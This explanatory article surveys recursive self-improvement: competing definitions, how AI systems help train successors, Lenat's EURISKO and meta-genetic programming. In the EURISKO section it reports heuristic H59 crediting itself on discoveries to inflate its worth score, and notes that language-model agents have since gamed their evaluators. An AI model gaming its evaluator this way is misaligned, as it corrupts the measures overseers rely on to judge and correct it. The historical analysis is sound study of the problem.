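# Recursive self-improvement through AI systems that improve the training of their successors, and its history in genetic programming

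## What counts as recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could improve the process that produces AI systems, so that each generation is better at producing the next. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes it as a chain in which an AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one still, and so on. Researchers have tried small versions of this since the 1970s. The earliest programs wrote their own rules of thumb. Later ones used genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by varying them, scoring them and keeping the better ones, and a few used the same method to improve the breeding procedure itself. Since about 2023, much of the work has moved to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the companies that make these models now use them to help make the next ones.

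It is unclear why the earlier systems did not clearly succeed, even though several could rewrite the procedure that was improving them. It is also unclear whether the recent cases are an early step toward recursive self-improvement or ordinary automation with a more ambitious name. Neither question can be answered without some agreement on what recursive self-improvement is, and the people who use the phrase in 2026 do not agree.

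### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's distinction

Discussions of recursive self-improvement usually start from an argument by the British mathematician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

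The first step of this loop is fairly convincing. If people built the machine and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their best work, which is the machine itself. A minor objection is that Good compared the machine with a single clever person, whereas large teams build machines. The later steps are less certain. The definition doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the one before, and if improvements get harder to find, the gains could shrink toward zero. Growth models address this problem. Good's argument also starts with a machine that already outperforms everyone, so it gives little guidance on systems that do some of the design work well and the rest badly, as every system built so far does.

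Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" in his writings of 2001 and 2007 for changes that expand a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance at a task (recounted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*). A chess program that plays a million games against itself gets better at chess, but it doesn't get better at learning if its learning rule stays the same. Yudkowsky made the same point about humans, who study, practise and use their discoveries to make more, but whose brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago.

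Zhang and colleagues also describe a 2015 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which expands the distinction into three levels. The lowest is self-modification with no gain in ability, as when a computer virus rewrites its own code. "Weak" recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and has diminishing returns. "Strong" recursive self-improvement improves the system's ability to improve, and Zhang and colleagues find no deployed system that has convincingly reached this level.

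### How people build a model, and where an AI system can take part

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its weights, together with a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Engineers first write code that fixes the model's layout, or architecture, and the procedure that will adjust the weights. They gather and clean the data, mostly text. They need thousands of AI chips, on which kernels (small, heavily used programs that each carry out one operation, such as matrix multiplication) do nearly all the arithmetic. Then comes the training run. The model predicts the next piece of a text, the code computes an error *L*, and every weight *w* moves a little in the direction that lowers the error:

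*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After the model has trained on enough text, a further stage rewards it for answers that a program can check, such as a correct sum or code that runs. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits this stage with much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics. The staff then test the model and use the results to help decide what to carry over into the next one. To turn a finished model into an agent that can do long tasks, they add a scaffold, which is ordinary code that gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

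An AI system can take part at any of these points: it can write training code, generate or filter data, speed up kernels, help lay out chips, diagnose problems in a training run, or grade test answers. A faster kernel makes every later run faster but doesn't change what a model learns from a given amount of training, whereas better data does. Changing the tests requires more care than either, because it changes what counts as an improvement, and the new tests may miss a mistake that the old ones might have caught.

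### Four processes with one name

In the literature "self-improvement" covers at least four processes, and they have rather little in common beyond the word.

The most modest form of self-improvement is revising an answer. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it. The final text may well be better, but the model is unchanged once the session ends. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore do not count a better draft as a lasting improvement of the system, even if somebody keeps the draft.

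A model can also train on data it has generated. In the STaR method, the model writes step-by-step solutions to problems, and engineers train it on the ones that reach the right answer. The improvement persists in the model's weights, but the procedure stays as its designers wrote it.

Rewriting a scaffold is a different case. STOP, an experiment that *Dalek* (2026) describes as a minimal form of the recursive loop, began with a short program that used a language model to raise the score of other programs. The researchers then gave this program its own code to improve. This revised the improver, the procedure that proposes and selects changes, but left the language model's weights unchanged.

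In the remaining process, an AI system improves the training of its successor, the next system it helps to build. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has helped speed up the training of the company's Gemini models. This process comes closest to what Good had in mind, because the gain ends up in a new and possibly more capable model.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. Of these, 393 cover improvement during use, which includes revised answers and rewritten scaffolds, and 340 cover training on a model's own data or rewards. Another 318 concern the evaluator, the test or measure that determines whether a change is kept. Only 139 are about AI systems doing AI research, and the last 60 cover theory, limits and safety. Nearly all of the 1,250 study what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement,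 in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard. Most work called recursive self-improvement is therefore very different from Good's machine, although the sample leans heavily toward recent work and misses whatever companies do not publish.

### Four questions to put to any case

Four questions separate these cases better than the label does:

1. What was improved, a product or the improver?
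2. Did the successor inherit the improvement?
3. Did the successor then improve faster on an equal budget?
4. Which decisions did people still make?

A formula from Liu and colleagues makes the difference between product and improver plain. They write one round of improvement as

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; *Φ*ₖ)

where *X* is the thing under revision, *Φ* is the feedback on it, and *I* is the improver in round *k*. Almost all engineering fits this formula with the same *I* in every round. A thousand rounds may then yield an excellent product and an improver no better than on the first day. As Liu and colleagues point out, a run of better and better agents does not by itself show that the ability to produce further gains has grown. For that, something found in one round has to change *I* in a later one.

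Inheritance matters because later improvements can build on a gain only if it is kept. If an agent finds a better way to run experiments and nobody stores it, the next agent has to start without it. When the next agent is a new model, the gain has to pass into that model's weights, its scaffold or the tools used to build it, and the new system has to use the gain.

The equal budget guards against an easy mistake. Suppose a model scores 40 on some test, its successor 50 and the next successor 62. The second gain is larger than the first, which looks like acceleration. But if the second round used ten times as many chips, the chips may explain all of it. The starting points differ too, and twelve points from 50 may be harder or easier to get than ten points from 40. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, sets the corresponding standard for its highest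 grade of evidence: the old and the new improver must start from the same learner, with matched resources and independent tests. If *G*(*I*, *M*, *B*) is the gain that improver *I* gets from model *M* with budget *B*, the requirement is

*G*(*I*₁, *M*, *B*) > *G*(*I*₀, *M*, *B*)

The decisions people still make affect both how fast the loop can run and who deserves credit for the gain. If researchers choose the goal, write the test and throw out the bad proposals, some of the improvement is their work. An interviewee told Der Spiegel (2026) that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably calls on anyone who claims autonomous self-improvement to specify how much people are involved, and where. A closed loop, in the strict sense, is a cycle of AI development in which no person chooses the goals, the tests or which changes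 to keep.

### Structural and effective recursion

Successors can inherit a change in how a system improves itself without improving any faster, so it is useful to distinguish structural from effective recursion. The terms derive from *The Last AI Built by Humans* (September 2026), by Duan, Liu and colleagues. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) summarizes the distinction, recursion is structural when a system changes its mechanism of improvement and its successors inherit and reuse the change. It is effective when the successors are also measurably better, on comparable budgets and by independent assessment. A system that rewrites its own search procedure and passes on the new version has achieved structural recursion even if the new version is worse. Duan and colleagues leave open whether effective gains can accumulate reliably over many generations.

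Showing that recursion is effective requires a controlled experiment. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) ranks the evidence on this basis. The weakest work only has machinery that could change the improver. Stronger work reports a gain but has no control to show where it came from. The strongest work runs the system again with the same learner and budget, withholds only what the improver had acquired, and measures what is lost. This test is easy to run on a small program but expensive for a laboratory that spends months and a growing budget on each new model, so the most prominent cases are also the hardest to judge.

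"Measurably better" can mean that a system finds solutions faster or that it can solve more problems. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, built a toy agent that repairs small logic programs by swapping their operators. In the largest version, which had 2,187 solvable targets, blind search needed an average of 1,094 calls to the checker, while an agent that remembered its failed test cases needed about ten. The agent's computing did not fall in proportion, since it still had to sift candidates itself. Both methods could solve exactly the same targets, and only changing which operators the agent was allowed to edit made new ones solvable. A higher reported score may not show which kind of improvement has occurred.

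### The definitions in use

People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is happening mostly disagree about how much of the work the AI must do. In the essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that existing AI tools were already helping researchers build better AI. He granted that this was different from a system updating its own code with full autonomy, but called it a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. By that standard, almost any useful coding assistant in an AI laboratory qualifies.

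In a 2026 essay summarised by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes recursive self-improvement as a continuum. At first, people write all the code. Then chatbots help them, later agents code on their own, and then agents delegate to other agents, which is where Anthropic places the present. In the final stage, agents design and train their successors. Anthropic considers current systems far along in carrying out work but well behind in judging which problems matter.

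*The Last AI Built by Humans* also has a scale, with five levels that run from AI that carries out improvements to AI that improves the process of improvement. Thirty-five researchers were behind the paper, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026), lists Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University and ByteDance among their institutions. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for robots, places its own loop on the first three levels of the scale and does not claim to reach the fifth.

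Helen Toner, director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, uses a stricter definition. AIChief's *RSI the new AGI and still impossible to pin down* reports her saying that laboratories are using AI for as much as they can, while the classic definition is "that there are no humans needed".

Toner's test and both scales measure autonomy, which is a poor proxy for recursion. Improvement can compound with people in the loop if each model makes researchers better at building the next. A fully automated loop can also run for a year without making progress. Yudkowsky's distinction concerned growth in the capacity to improve, and a laboratory could reach the far end of Anthropic's continuum without any such growth.

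Salvaggio, writing in November 2026, questions a different part of the phrase, asking what the "self" is. The agents that now work in large groups are copies of one trained model. They bring little variety to a problem, so Salvaggio expects a closed loop of them to converge on the same few tasks. Each loop also depends on an automatic signal to replace a particular human judgement, and a signal that works for code may have no equivalent for choosing a research direction.

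*From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that "self" is a structural term, meaning only that the process refers back to itself, and that "auto-improvement" would do as well. This answers any worry about selfhood in a philosophical sense, but it leaves open where the system ends, which is Salvaggio's better point. If the system is a single model, hardly anything in 2026 improves itself, because people and other software do so much of the work. If the system is a whole laboratory, including its staff and chips, the term covers far too much. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so by that standard the chip industry has been recursively improving itself for just as long.

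## EURISKO and heuristics that write heuristics, 1976 to 1984

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began planning EURISKO, a program whose rules of thumb could rewrite one another. He did most of this work at Stanford University. EURISKO grew out of his earlier program AM (Automated Mathematician), which explored mathematics for a while and then stopped finding much of interest.

### AM and why it dried up

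AM started with elementary concepts of set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for deciding what to try next. It kept an agenda of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and repeatedly carried out the highest-priority one. Some heuristics built new concepts from old ones, and others rated how interesting the results were. In this way AM got from sets to arithmetic and prime numbers. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat played down the discovery of arithmetic because AM already had bags, which are sets that allow repeats and are the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic.

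AM defined each concept by a short program in the language Lisp, which tested whether a given object was an example. The definition of a set of sets was, in effect:

*SetOfSets*(*s*) = *Set*(*s*) and *Set*(*x*) for every *x* in *s*

AM could generalise this concept by replacing "Set" with "List" throughout the definition, which gives a test for lists of lists. It then treated the new code as the definition of a concept and looked for examples and patterns. This worked surprisingly often when definitions were a couple of lines long. But AM built new definitions out of old ones, so they grew, and once they reached half a page the same edits seldom produced anything useful.

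Lenat first attributed AM's limits to its inability to write new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. The problem looked simple to fix by treating heuristics as another subject, like sets or numbers, for the existing heuristics to explore. The early results were terrible, and Lenat needed about six years to get a version that worked.

### One cycle of EURISKO

EURISKO stored each concept and each heuristic as a record, or unit, with labelled entries called slots. Because they shared this form, a heuristic that could edit concepts could also edit heuristics. Lenat stored the program's main loop in the same form. EURISKO was therefore a self-referential system, meaning that it could change its own improver, although in practice it could change only part of it. Lenat had hoped the program would rewrite its own control code, but reported that this "has always resulted in bugs".

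EURISKO starts each cycle with a topic, such as games or number theory, which has its own agenda of tasks. It takes the top task and rechecks the reasons for doing it. If the task's priority has dropped below that of the next one, EURISKO puts it back on the agenda and takes the new top task. Otherwise, it gathers the heuristics attached to the task's concept or to more general concepts. Each heuristic has a quick test for whether it might apply and a slower test to confirm that it does. EURISKO runs the actions of those that pass, which may create new units, including new heuristics. A post-mortem then records what succeeded and how much time and memory the task took. If the task failed, it usually returns to the agenda with new tasks that might help it succeed later.

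Every unit also has a score from 0 to 1,000 for its worth to the program, which depends partly on how much computing time it has wasted and how many changes to it have proved useful. The unit for a weapon called the energy gun started at 500. EURISKO spent some time looking for analogies between it and other weapons, found little, and cut the score to 400. A separate score for how useful energy guns were to have on a ship fell from 500 to 100, because in simulated battles affordable armour could make a ship immune to them.

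### Changing a heuristic

Lenat describes one case in which EURISKO edited a heuristic, H12. The program had used H12 many times, and a second heuristic, for generalising any operator with a long record of success, put the task of generalising H12 on the agenda. When EURISKO reached that task, a third heuristic changed the AND that joined the conditions in H12's quick test to OR.

The new version, H12′, passed its quick test far more often because it now needed to meet only one of the conditions. But it passed the slower test no more often than before, so the extra attempts were wasted, and the quick test was no faster to run. EURISKO deleted H12′, then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. These included one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions and one against changing the main connective in a slot. Most were probably too sweeping, so the program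 followed each only some of the time and recorded how well each worked. The first, and a variant of another, became permanent.

This changed the improver itself, because a failure in one round altered how the program would propose changes in later rounds. It is therefore fair to call EURISKO structurally recursive. It is much less clear whether the recursion was effective, because Lenat reports no run without the new heuristics for comparison. The closest comparison he reports is a simulation of biological evolution, in which mutation guided by heuristics made rapid progress while random mutation made almost none. He gives no figures for it, and it shows only that heuristics helped find better organisms, not that they helped find better heuristics.

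The results in other fields were mixed. After about 500 hours on mathematics, EURISKO had considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting. Eleven of the 200 were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful one specific to set theory or number theory. In another experiment, the program modified its own code. It had learned that EQ, a fast Lisp test for equality, was a special case of the slower EQUAL, and it swapped one for the other wherever it could. Most replacements of EQUAL by EQ introduced bugs, and most replacements the other way were useless, but a few of the changes improved the program.

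### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO is best known for winning the 1981 and 1982 national tournaments of Traveller, a science-fiction game. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, each with about 50 adjustable features. The battles took little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet usually won.

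Lenat typed in 146 units describing the game, added three heuristics for running simulations, and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships much like those most players would bring. EURISKO varied the fleet and fought simulated battles. After each battle, it compared the two fleets and proposed several rules that could each explain the result. If it could not choose between them from past battles, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others. EURISKO made its early changes at random, then increasingly used the surviving rules to choose what to vary.

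The fleet that won in 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missiles. In a typical battle the enemy's 20 big ships destroyed about 15 of EURISKO's in the first exchange of fire and lost about 5. After four exchanges the enemy was down to one ship and EURISKO still had 46. Several opponents resigned early. The fleet also included a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit, a design EURISKO adopted after a lifeboat outlasted the rest of its side in a simulation.

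Lenat openly said that these were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. This trick would be no use to a real navy, but it was good play in the tournament, which used the same rules as the simulation.

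The organisers closed the loopholes for 1982, and EURISKO won again with fast ships that had no armour. This second win is the best evidence that what it had learned carried over. Many of the old designs were now illegal, but most of its general heuristics still held. One of them advised seeking a nearly, but not quite, extreme solution, and it quickly led to an almost defenceless ship that decided the final. Nobody ran the program under the new tournament rules without its old heuristics, so their contribution is hard to measure. According to a page on the forum LessWrong, the organisers then threatened to cancel the contest if Lenat entered again. In the paper he revised three months after the second win, Lenat mentions no threat and looks forward to the 1983 tournament.

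Lenat credited himself with about 60 per cent of the victory and EURISKO with 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won alone. The program ran for some 1,300 hours, mostly overnight. Each morning Lenat went through its output, removed heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. The percentages are a guess, but the process was not a closed loop, since a person decided every day which changes to keep.

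### The heuristic that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues examined it and at first could not see why its worth was so high. They eventually worked out that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth.

The fault lay in the worth score, which served as the evaluator. It was supposed to track how much a heuristic contributed, but it relied on a record of which heuristic had discovered what, and heuristics could write to that record. A heuristic that added its name everywhere in the record would therefore outscore one that made occasional discoveries. It would also run more often, because EURISKO preferred heuristics of high worth, other things being equal. The program needed no notion of cheating to do this. The same kind of search found both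 this loophole and the crew loophole, but this one was in Lenat's own rules, and the high score it produced was of no use to him.

The fault was harder to repair than to find, because heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code and could in principle alter any safeguard written there. Lenat finally set aside a small body of code that the rest of the program could not change. This made EURISKO more dependable, but only by preventing it from changing part of itself. Another heuristic, that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, did less damage because it was among the first that EURISKO deleted.

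*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on open-ended AI, treats EURISKO as an early attempt at a system that extends its own evaluator. It treats heuristics like H59 as parasites on the criterion that scored them. This reading seems right, and agents built on language models have since gamed their evaluators in similar ways. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, also considers reliable internal evaluation an unsolved problem for modern systems.

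### Why the programs worked at all

By 1984 Lenat had a different explanation for AM's success. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) attributed it mainly to representation, the notation a program uses for its concepts. Lisp grew out of mathematics, and many common mathematical ideas are very short Lisp programs, so a small random change to such a program has a good chance of producing another meaningful idea. Lenat had already conceded in his 1983 paper that AM was really exploring small Lisp programs, which made its success look "much more like a fluke".

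Heuristics do not fit Lisp as naturally. In the first attempts, each heuristic was two blocks of code, one for its conditions and one for its actions, and some blocks ran to more than a page. Almost any edit broke them. Lenat gradually divided the blocks among dozens of specialised slots. This shrank the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and the old edits began to give useful results again.

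This explanation, if correct, accounts for much of why the gains did not compound. Each success makes the next definition longer and harder to edit, so the notation has to improve along with the heuristics. EURISKO could add slots itself, as it did when the list of parts in its computer-chip designs grew too long, but Lenat described this as rare. He did most of the redesign that made the program better at improving itself.

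Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that AM's performance was impressive but its techniques were obscure, and they doubted that anyone could tell why it had worked. They used AM as an example of a wider fault in AI research, in which researchers built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the ideas behind them. Lenat and Brown's paper came directly after theirs in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

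Lenat had drafted a reply in October 1982. He strongly agreed with the moral but wished the critics had picked someone else's program. He admitted that the 243 rules listed in his thesis corresponded to about 150 in the code, some of them very big. He insisted that the control loop worked as he had described it, but said he had not described the rules adequately. This was a substantial concession, because the program did its mathematics through the rules.

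In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, Dietterich (1987) counted three successive explanations from Lenat. Lenat first credited AM's heuristics, then its notation, and in 1987 said that such programs eventually stall because they lack common-sense knowledge. Nobody had tested any of these explanations. Dietterich suspected that AM's operations for making new concepts produced interesting ones at a high rate, whatever the notation. Weimin Shen at Carnegie Mellon University had applied a set of such operations by brute force and obtained addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more, without editing the code of the starting concepts. Dietterich also believed that AM very rarely edited definitions, although Lenat had described such editing as typical.

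Lenat deserves some credit for trying to explain and fix AM's problems. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, described this effort as a novelty, since AI researchers usually abandoned a project after a few examples. Haase reimplemented EURISKO at MIT as a program called Cyrano, which also got from set theory to numbers.

### The recovered source code

For decades nobody could check these claims against the programs, because Lenat said he had kept no copies. After he died in 2023, his password-protected files in an archive of Stanford's AI laboratory became public. That November a programmer found AM, EURISKO and some Traveller files there, as White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. A second programmer soon had EURISKO running with almost no changes. The repository *EURISKO*, by seveno4, explains how to start the program but reports no results. *Eurisko lives*,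 posted on a forum for Traveller players, relayed a promise to release the Traveller material later.

So far the code has shown little more than that EURISKO existed and runs, which is still worth knowing because so few people had seen the program. A proper check would resemble the one in *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming*, in which Shrager, Pitman and Golec (2026) ran the original code of two other early programs and compared the output with the published examples. An AI coding assistant did much of the work. One example from a 1963 paper failed until they removed an entry from the program's data, which suggests that the published result came from an earlier version.

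No comparable study of AM or EURISKO seems to have appeared. A study of AM could settle the disagreement between Lenat and Dietterich by counting how often the program edited its definitions. EURISKO would be harder to check, because rerunning the Traveller search would also require the decisions Lenat made each morning.

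## Genetic programming applied to itself, 1987 to 2016

EURISKO depended on heuristics that Lenat had largely written himself and on his judgement each morning. Genetic programming needs neither, so it can run unattended for as long as a computer is available. From 1987 a few researchers tried to use it to improve its own rules for changing programs. If this worked, better rules would produce better programs, including still better rules.

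### How genetic programming works

Most genetic programming systems store a program as a tree. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* uses the example max(*x*·*x*, *x* + 3·*y*). The root of this tree is "max", with one branch for *x*·*x* and another for *x* + 3·*y*. Each branch is a complete expression, so a computer can cut it off and attach it elsewhere, and the resulting code will still run.

Suppose the task is to find a formula that gives 0, 2, 6 and 12 when *x* is 0, 1, 2 and 3. The system starts with random trees and scores each one by adding up its errors on the four cases, so a lower score is better. A tiny starting population might look like this:

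| Program | Outputs for *x* = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *x* | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 8 |
| (*x*·*x*) − 1 | −1, 0, 3, 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 16 |
| *x*·*x*·*x* | 0, 1, 8, 27 | 18 |

The system then selects parents, favouring programs with low errors. It might pick the top two. Crossover cuts a random branch from each parent and swaps them. If it swaps the second *x* in *x* + *x* for the *x*·*x* in the other parent, one child is *x* + (*x*·*x*), which has no error. The other child is *x* − 1, with an error of 18.

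Mutation makes a random change to one program. Changing the plus sign in *x* + *x* to a multiplication sign gives *x*·*x*, which has an error of 6, lower than its parent's. But a mutation can just as easily turn the perfect program into *x* − (*x*·*x*), which has an error of 28, higher than that of any program in the starting population.

A real run uses hundreds or thousands of programs and repeats these steps for dozens of generations. Ordinary genetic programming improves these programs but not the variation operators, here mutation and crossover, which stay as the programmer wrote them.

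Cramer described the evolution of small tree-shaped programs in 1985. Two years later, Dickmanns, Schmidhuber and Winklhofer wrote a genetic algorithm in the programming language Prolog at the Technical University of Munich. Langdon lists the work as a report for an advanced practical course in *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Jurgen Schmidhuber*. Schmidhuber (2020) describes it in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* as probably the first paper on evolving programs of unlimited size in a language that can express any computation. John Koza made the method widely known with a long book in 1992, after five years of showing that a single technique could solve 81 quite different problems.

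### Schmidhuber's hierarchy

Schmidhuber was dissatisfied with the simple mutation and crossover used in the Prolog project. In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), he argued that no small set of algorithms could capture learning. He wrote that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. He thought the process could continue to further levels, since the strategies for improving strategies could also be improved.

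One of his proposals, which he called meta-evolution, uses a stack of program pools. Programs in the bottom pool attempt the task. Programs in the next pool modify those in the bottom pool, and the system rewards them according to how well the bottom pool then performs. Programs in a third pool modify the modifiers, and in principle more pools can be added without limit.

Schmidhuber found the separate levels unnatural, so in the thesis he also explored a way to merge them. Influenced partly by EURISKO, he built a simple language whose programs could refer to themselves and extend the language, and put it under pressure to organise itself. He wrote that the results "are not suited to show concrete cases of self-reference", that the available computers were clearly too weak to make meaningful self-reference likely in a reasonable time, and that the thesis was more a source of inspiration than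 a practical guide.

Decades later, in the slides *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, Schmidhuber called the thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI". The claim is defensible if the emphasis is on "design", since meta-evolution was far more specific than Good's 1965 argument and applied to any kind of program. But EURISKO was already a running system that edited its own heuristics. In *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994), Schmidhuber discounted EURISKO and other earlier work because too much of each system was unmodifiable, or because it had no convincing method of credit assignment, meaning a way to work out which earlier changes contributed to later success. He acknowledged in the same report that his own self-referential language of 1987 had no convincing method either.

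In that report, revised in January 1995, he also called genetic programming's mutation and crossover "dumb" search strategies because they do not adapt. After trying a million programs, a standard system mutates the next one the same way it mutated the first, without using the earlier results to judge which changes are likely to help.

Schmidhuber was nearly as critical of a common remedy, which was to use one learning method to tune the settings of another, such as a genetic algorithm that adjusts a neural network's learning rate. He thought that the extra level typically "just defers the credit assignment problem". Somebody still has to write the rule that scores the top level, and if that rule rewards the wrong thing, it will misdirect every level below. His alternative, later called the success-story algorithm, let a system change how it learns and undid changes that were not followed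 by faster reward.

### What each extra level costs

A more practical problem with a stack of pools is also the number of evaluations it needs. For example, an ordinary run with 1,000 programs and 50 generations needs 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 evaluations, each of which runs one program on the task and scores it.

The most direct way to test a variation operator is to do a whole run with it and look at the best program it produces. Luck plays a large part in any single run, so ten runs are a reasonable minimum. At 50,000 evaluations per run, each operator takes 500,000 evaluations to test, and a search that tests 2,000 operators needs a billion. Even 2,000 operators is a small search compared with the original run, which tried 50,000 programs.

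Now add a level, and look for a better way to vary the operators. Scoring one candidate means repeating the billion-evaluation search ten times. Testing 2,000 candidates takes 20 trillion evaluations. In general, with *n* levels above the ordinary run, the cost is

*C*ₙ = 50,000 × 20,000ⁿ

At a thousand evaluations a second, the ordinary run takes 50 seconds, the search for an operator takes just under 12 days, and the level above that takes about 630 years. A computer a million times faster would finish that level in under six hours, but would need more than a decade for the next one.

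Even the first extra level saves computation overall only if people use the result a great deal. Suppose the billion evaluations yield an operator that halves the number of evaluations in every later run. If each run then saves 25,000 evaluations, it takes 40,000 runs to make up for the billion. This could be worthwhile for an operator that works on many problems or helps with much larger runs, but it makes little sense for a single task.

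These figures assume that every operator gets ten full runs, which is wasteful. A researcher could abandon bad operators early or test them on smaller problems. The later experiments went further and scored the operators during a single run, while the programs those operators modified were also evolving. This took far less computation but made it much harder to tell which operators were good.

### Operators that evolve alongside the programs

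Astro Teller, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, used graphs instead of the usual trees to represent programs that classified signals such as images and sounds. Execution in these graphs moves from point to point and can loop. Trees have obvious places to cut and graft, but nobody knew the right way to do crossover between two arbitrary graphs, so Teller (1996) set out in *Evolving Programmers* to evolve one.

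His "SMART" operators were themselves programs that took other programs, usually two, as input and returned altered versions. They could start out as random code. The system used them to recombine programs in the main population, then scored them by comparing their output programs with the input programs. Higher-scoring operators survived and reproduced.

Looking back on this work in *Algorithm Evolution with Internal Reinforcement for Signal Understanding*, Teller (1998) reported that the evolved operators did better than random recombination. That is progress, since the operators had to discover how to handle graphs. But random recombination is a weak baseline, and the result doesn't show that the evolved operators would have beaten a good one written by hand. Teller had positive results only for graphs, and he acknowledged that the 1996 work did not prove that such complex programs could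 be evolved directly without serious difficulty.

By 1998 Teller had moved to a different method. The evolved operators were hard to understand, and he came to think that a good operator needs to examine in some detail the program it is changing. His new system estimated how much each part of a program contributed to its answers, and used these estimates to choose where to mutate and what to swap. The improver was better, but this time he had designed the improvement himself, much as Lenat had redesigned EURISKO's notation.

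In *Meta-Genetic Programming* (1998), Bruce Edmonds of Manchester Metropolitan University tried the idea on ordinary trees, which allowed a comparison with standard genetic programming. He evolved logical expressions built from AND, OR, NOT and four true-or-false inputs. The task was parity, which means telling whether the number of true inputs is odd or even. Parity is difficult to evolve because very few short expressions compute it. The four inputs have 16 possible combinations, so a program could score up to 16, less a small penalty for size.

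The system had three levels:

- a population of 600 logical expressions, which tried to solve the problem
- a population of 200 operators, also stored as trees, which modified the expressions
- a fixed set of ten simple operators, which modified the 200

An operator tree was a short set of instructions for making a new expression from two parents. It could move to another point in a parent or substitute a piece of one parent into the other. For example, an operator with one substitution could put a random branch of one parent at a random point in the other, which is half of ordinary crossover. Other operators could make several substitutions in a row. The operators at the top never changed. Nine made the single random substitution described above, and one made plain copies.

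The first trials failed because the operators destroyed the variety in the population. To investigate, Edmonds applied 200 random operators to 50 pairs of expressions each, drawn from a population of 10,000. The average score rose only from 4.01 to 4.06, slightly less than selection alone would have achieved. The spread of scores fell from 0.64 to 0.58, and the trees became shallower. Operators equivalent to half of ordinary crossover did particularly poorly on average score, lowering it by about 2 per cent, but they preserved variety. Edmonds concluded that a small average gain may matter less than an occasional large one, provided the population stays varied.

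Edmonds then removed three instructions from the language the operators were written in, because operators that used them tended to reduce variety. He also had to adjust how the system scored the operators. An operator's basic score was the average ratio of an expression's fitness after the change to its fitness before. Most operators that changed an expression scored below one, since most changes make a program worse. Operators that copied their input scored exactly one, so they quickly took over. Edmonds penalised these copiers heavily, averaged each operator's score over three generations, and gave new operators a starting score of one. He also had to rank the operators to magnify the tiny differences between their scores.

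With these repairs, the best run of meta-genetic programming found a perfect solution after 36 generations, 28,800 evaluations and 1,050 minutes of computing. The best run of standard genetic programming took 93 generations, 55,800 evaluations and 2,380 minutes. The 28,800 evaluations include those of the operators, since each generation used 600 evaluations for expressions and 200 for operators. Edmonds did six runs of each kind and described the best ones as typical.

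*Meta-Genetic Programming* (Edmonds, 2001), the journal version, reports 14 runs of each kind and gives the same figures for the best ones. The larger set is less favourable to the evolved operators, which made steady progress up to a point and then stopped, whereas standard genetic programming slowed but never quite stopped. The system was also fragile. Operators with several substitutions could make the expressions grow very fast, which slowed the run. When Edmonds imposed a soft limit of 10 on tree depth, progress ended as soon as the population reached it, after about 30 generations. By then the surviving operators were effectively copying their inputs again.

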